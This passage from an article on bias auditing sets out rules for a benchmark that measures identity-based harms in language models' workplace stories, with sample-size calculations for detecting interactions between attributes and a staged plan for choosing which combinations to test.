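Logic puzzles are an unusual way to convey someone's race, and the extra reasoning they require may itself have affected the decisions. Shafiei and colleagues reply that a general disturbance should have changed favourable and unfavourable decisions alike. Their study examined decisions rather than depictions, but a benchmark for stories could check for the same problem by sometimes implying identity through names and other details.

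### A design for a better benchmark

A benchmark for workplace stories could avoid all five weaknesses if its designers followed these rules:

1. **Assign attributes independently.** If most of the disabled characters were also poor, an auditor would struggle to separate the effect of disability from that of poverty.
2. **Use many prompts for each combination.** It is best to collect one story per prompt.
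3. **Write sets of four for rare combinations.** One set could contain an older Native American woman, a younger Native American woman, an older white woman and a younger white woman, with everything else in the prompt identical. These four versions are enough to measure the interaction between age and race among women.
4. **Let the model write freely.** People from the groups concerned should read a random sample of stories and define the harms before anyone counts them.
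5. **Vary how the model learns about identity.** Some prompts should state it and others imply it. A further set should leave it open, to test for omission.
6. **Report every cell.** Each should have its count, a direct estimate and a pooled estimate, both with intervals. Each set of four should also have an estimate of the interaction.

Each panel of readers should judge some stories from all four cells, and the report should show where the panels disagree. If Native American readers judged only the stories about Native Americans and white readers judged only the others, a difference between the cells might come from the readers instead of the model.

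The designers should also keep some prompts private, as Nadeem and colleagues did with part of StereoSet. Otherwise a developer could train a model to pass the test without changing how it writes about these groups elsewhere.

### How much data an interaction needs

An interaction needs four times as much data as a main effect of the same size. For a set of four cells with rates near *p*, the number of independent stories per cell is

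*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4*p*(1 − *p*)/δ²,

where δ is the size of the interaction, measured with the four-part formula used for caste and class. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real interaction. If *p* is 20% and δ is 5 percentage points, *n* is about 2,000, or 8,000 stories for the whole set.

The last column below applies a Bonferroni correction for 100 tests.

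| What the auditor wants to detect | Stories per cell, one test | Stories per cell, 100 tests |
|---|---|---|
| A 5-point gap between women and men | 500 | 1,200 |
| A 5-point interaction | 2,000 | 4,800 |
| A 10-point interaction | 500 | 1,200 |

Using the same prompts for all four cells reduces the number of stories needed. If outcomes from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2, detecting a 5-point interaction takes about 1,600 stories per cell instead of 2,000.

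Testing for an interaction between three attributes takes more stories. To test whether age, race and gender together have an effect that no pair of them explains, an auditor needs eight cells. Detecting a 5-point effect then takes about 4,000 stories in each cell, or 32,000 in total.

Reading the stories is usually harder than generating them. If three people each spend a minute on every story, 8,000 stories require 400 hours of reading. At 2,000 stories per cell, the full grid of 2,592 cells would have 5.2 million stories and require about 259,000 hours, or roughly 130 years of full-time work for one person.

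A program can do some of this labelling if people check its labels in every cell. If its labels had a correlation of 0.8 with the readers' judgements, and it labelled far more stories than they could read, prediction-powered inference would give the same precision from reading 720 stories per cell as from reading 2,000 without the program. Reading for the set of four would take 144 hours instead of 400.

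### Choosing which combinations to test

An auditor should first decide which combinations of groups need an interaction test. Estimating the rate for one combined group to within 5 points takes only about 250 stories, an eighth of the number needed to test for a 5-point interaction, and is enough to show whether a model often harms that group. The interaction test matters most when a developer needs to know whether removing the separate biases would solve the problem.

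A cheap first round can cover the whole grid. With 64 stories per cell, it would take about 166,000 stories and count only outcomes that a program can code reliably, such as subordinate roles. In the earlier example, pooled estimates from samples of this size had a typical error of 3.5 points. The auditor could then choose cells for closer study from three sources:

- cells where either the direct or the pooled estimate is high
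- groups whose members have reported harm, including harms that the program can't recognise
- a random sample of the remaining cells

The random sample is a check on the other two sources. Without it, the auditor would know nothing about the cells that neither the program nor the community had flagged. If 60 randomly chosen cells had no serious harm, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the unflagged cells had any.

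The second round needs new stories. A budget of 200,000 stories is enough for 25 sets of four cells at 2,000 stories per cell. Correcting for multiple tests raises the number needed to roughly 3,600 per cell, so the same budget covers only about 13 sets.

The auditor could test about four times as many sets by looking only for interactions of 10 points or more, though the extra tests would offset some of that gain. If members of a small group have time to read only a few hundred stories, even a 10-point interaction may be too small to detect. In that case, the benchmark should report the group's own rate with its interval and leave open whether there is an interaction.
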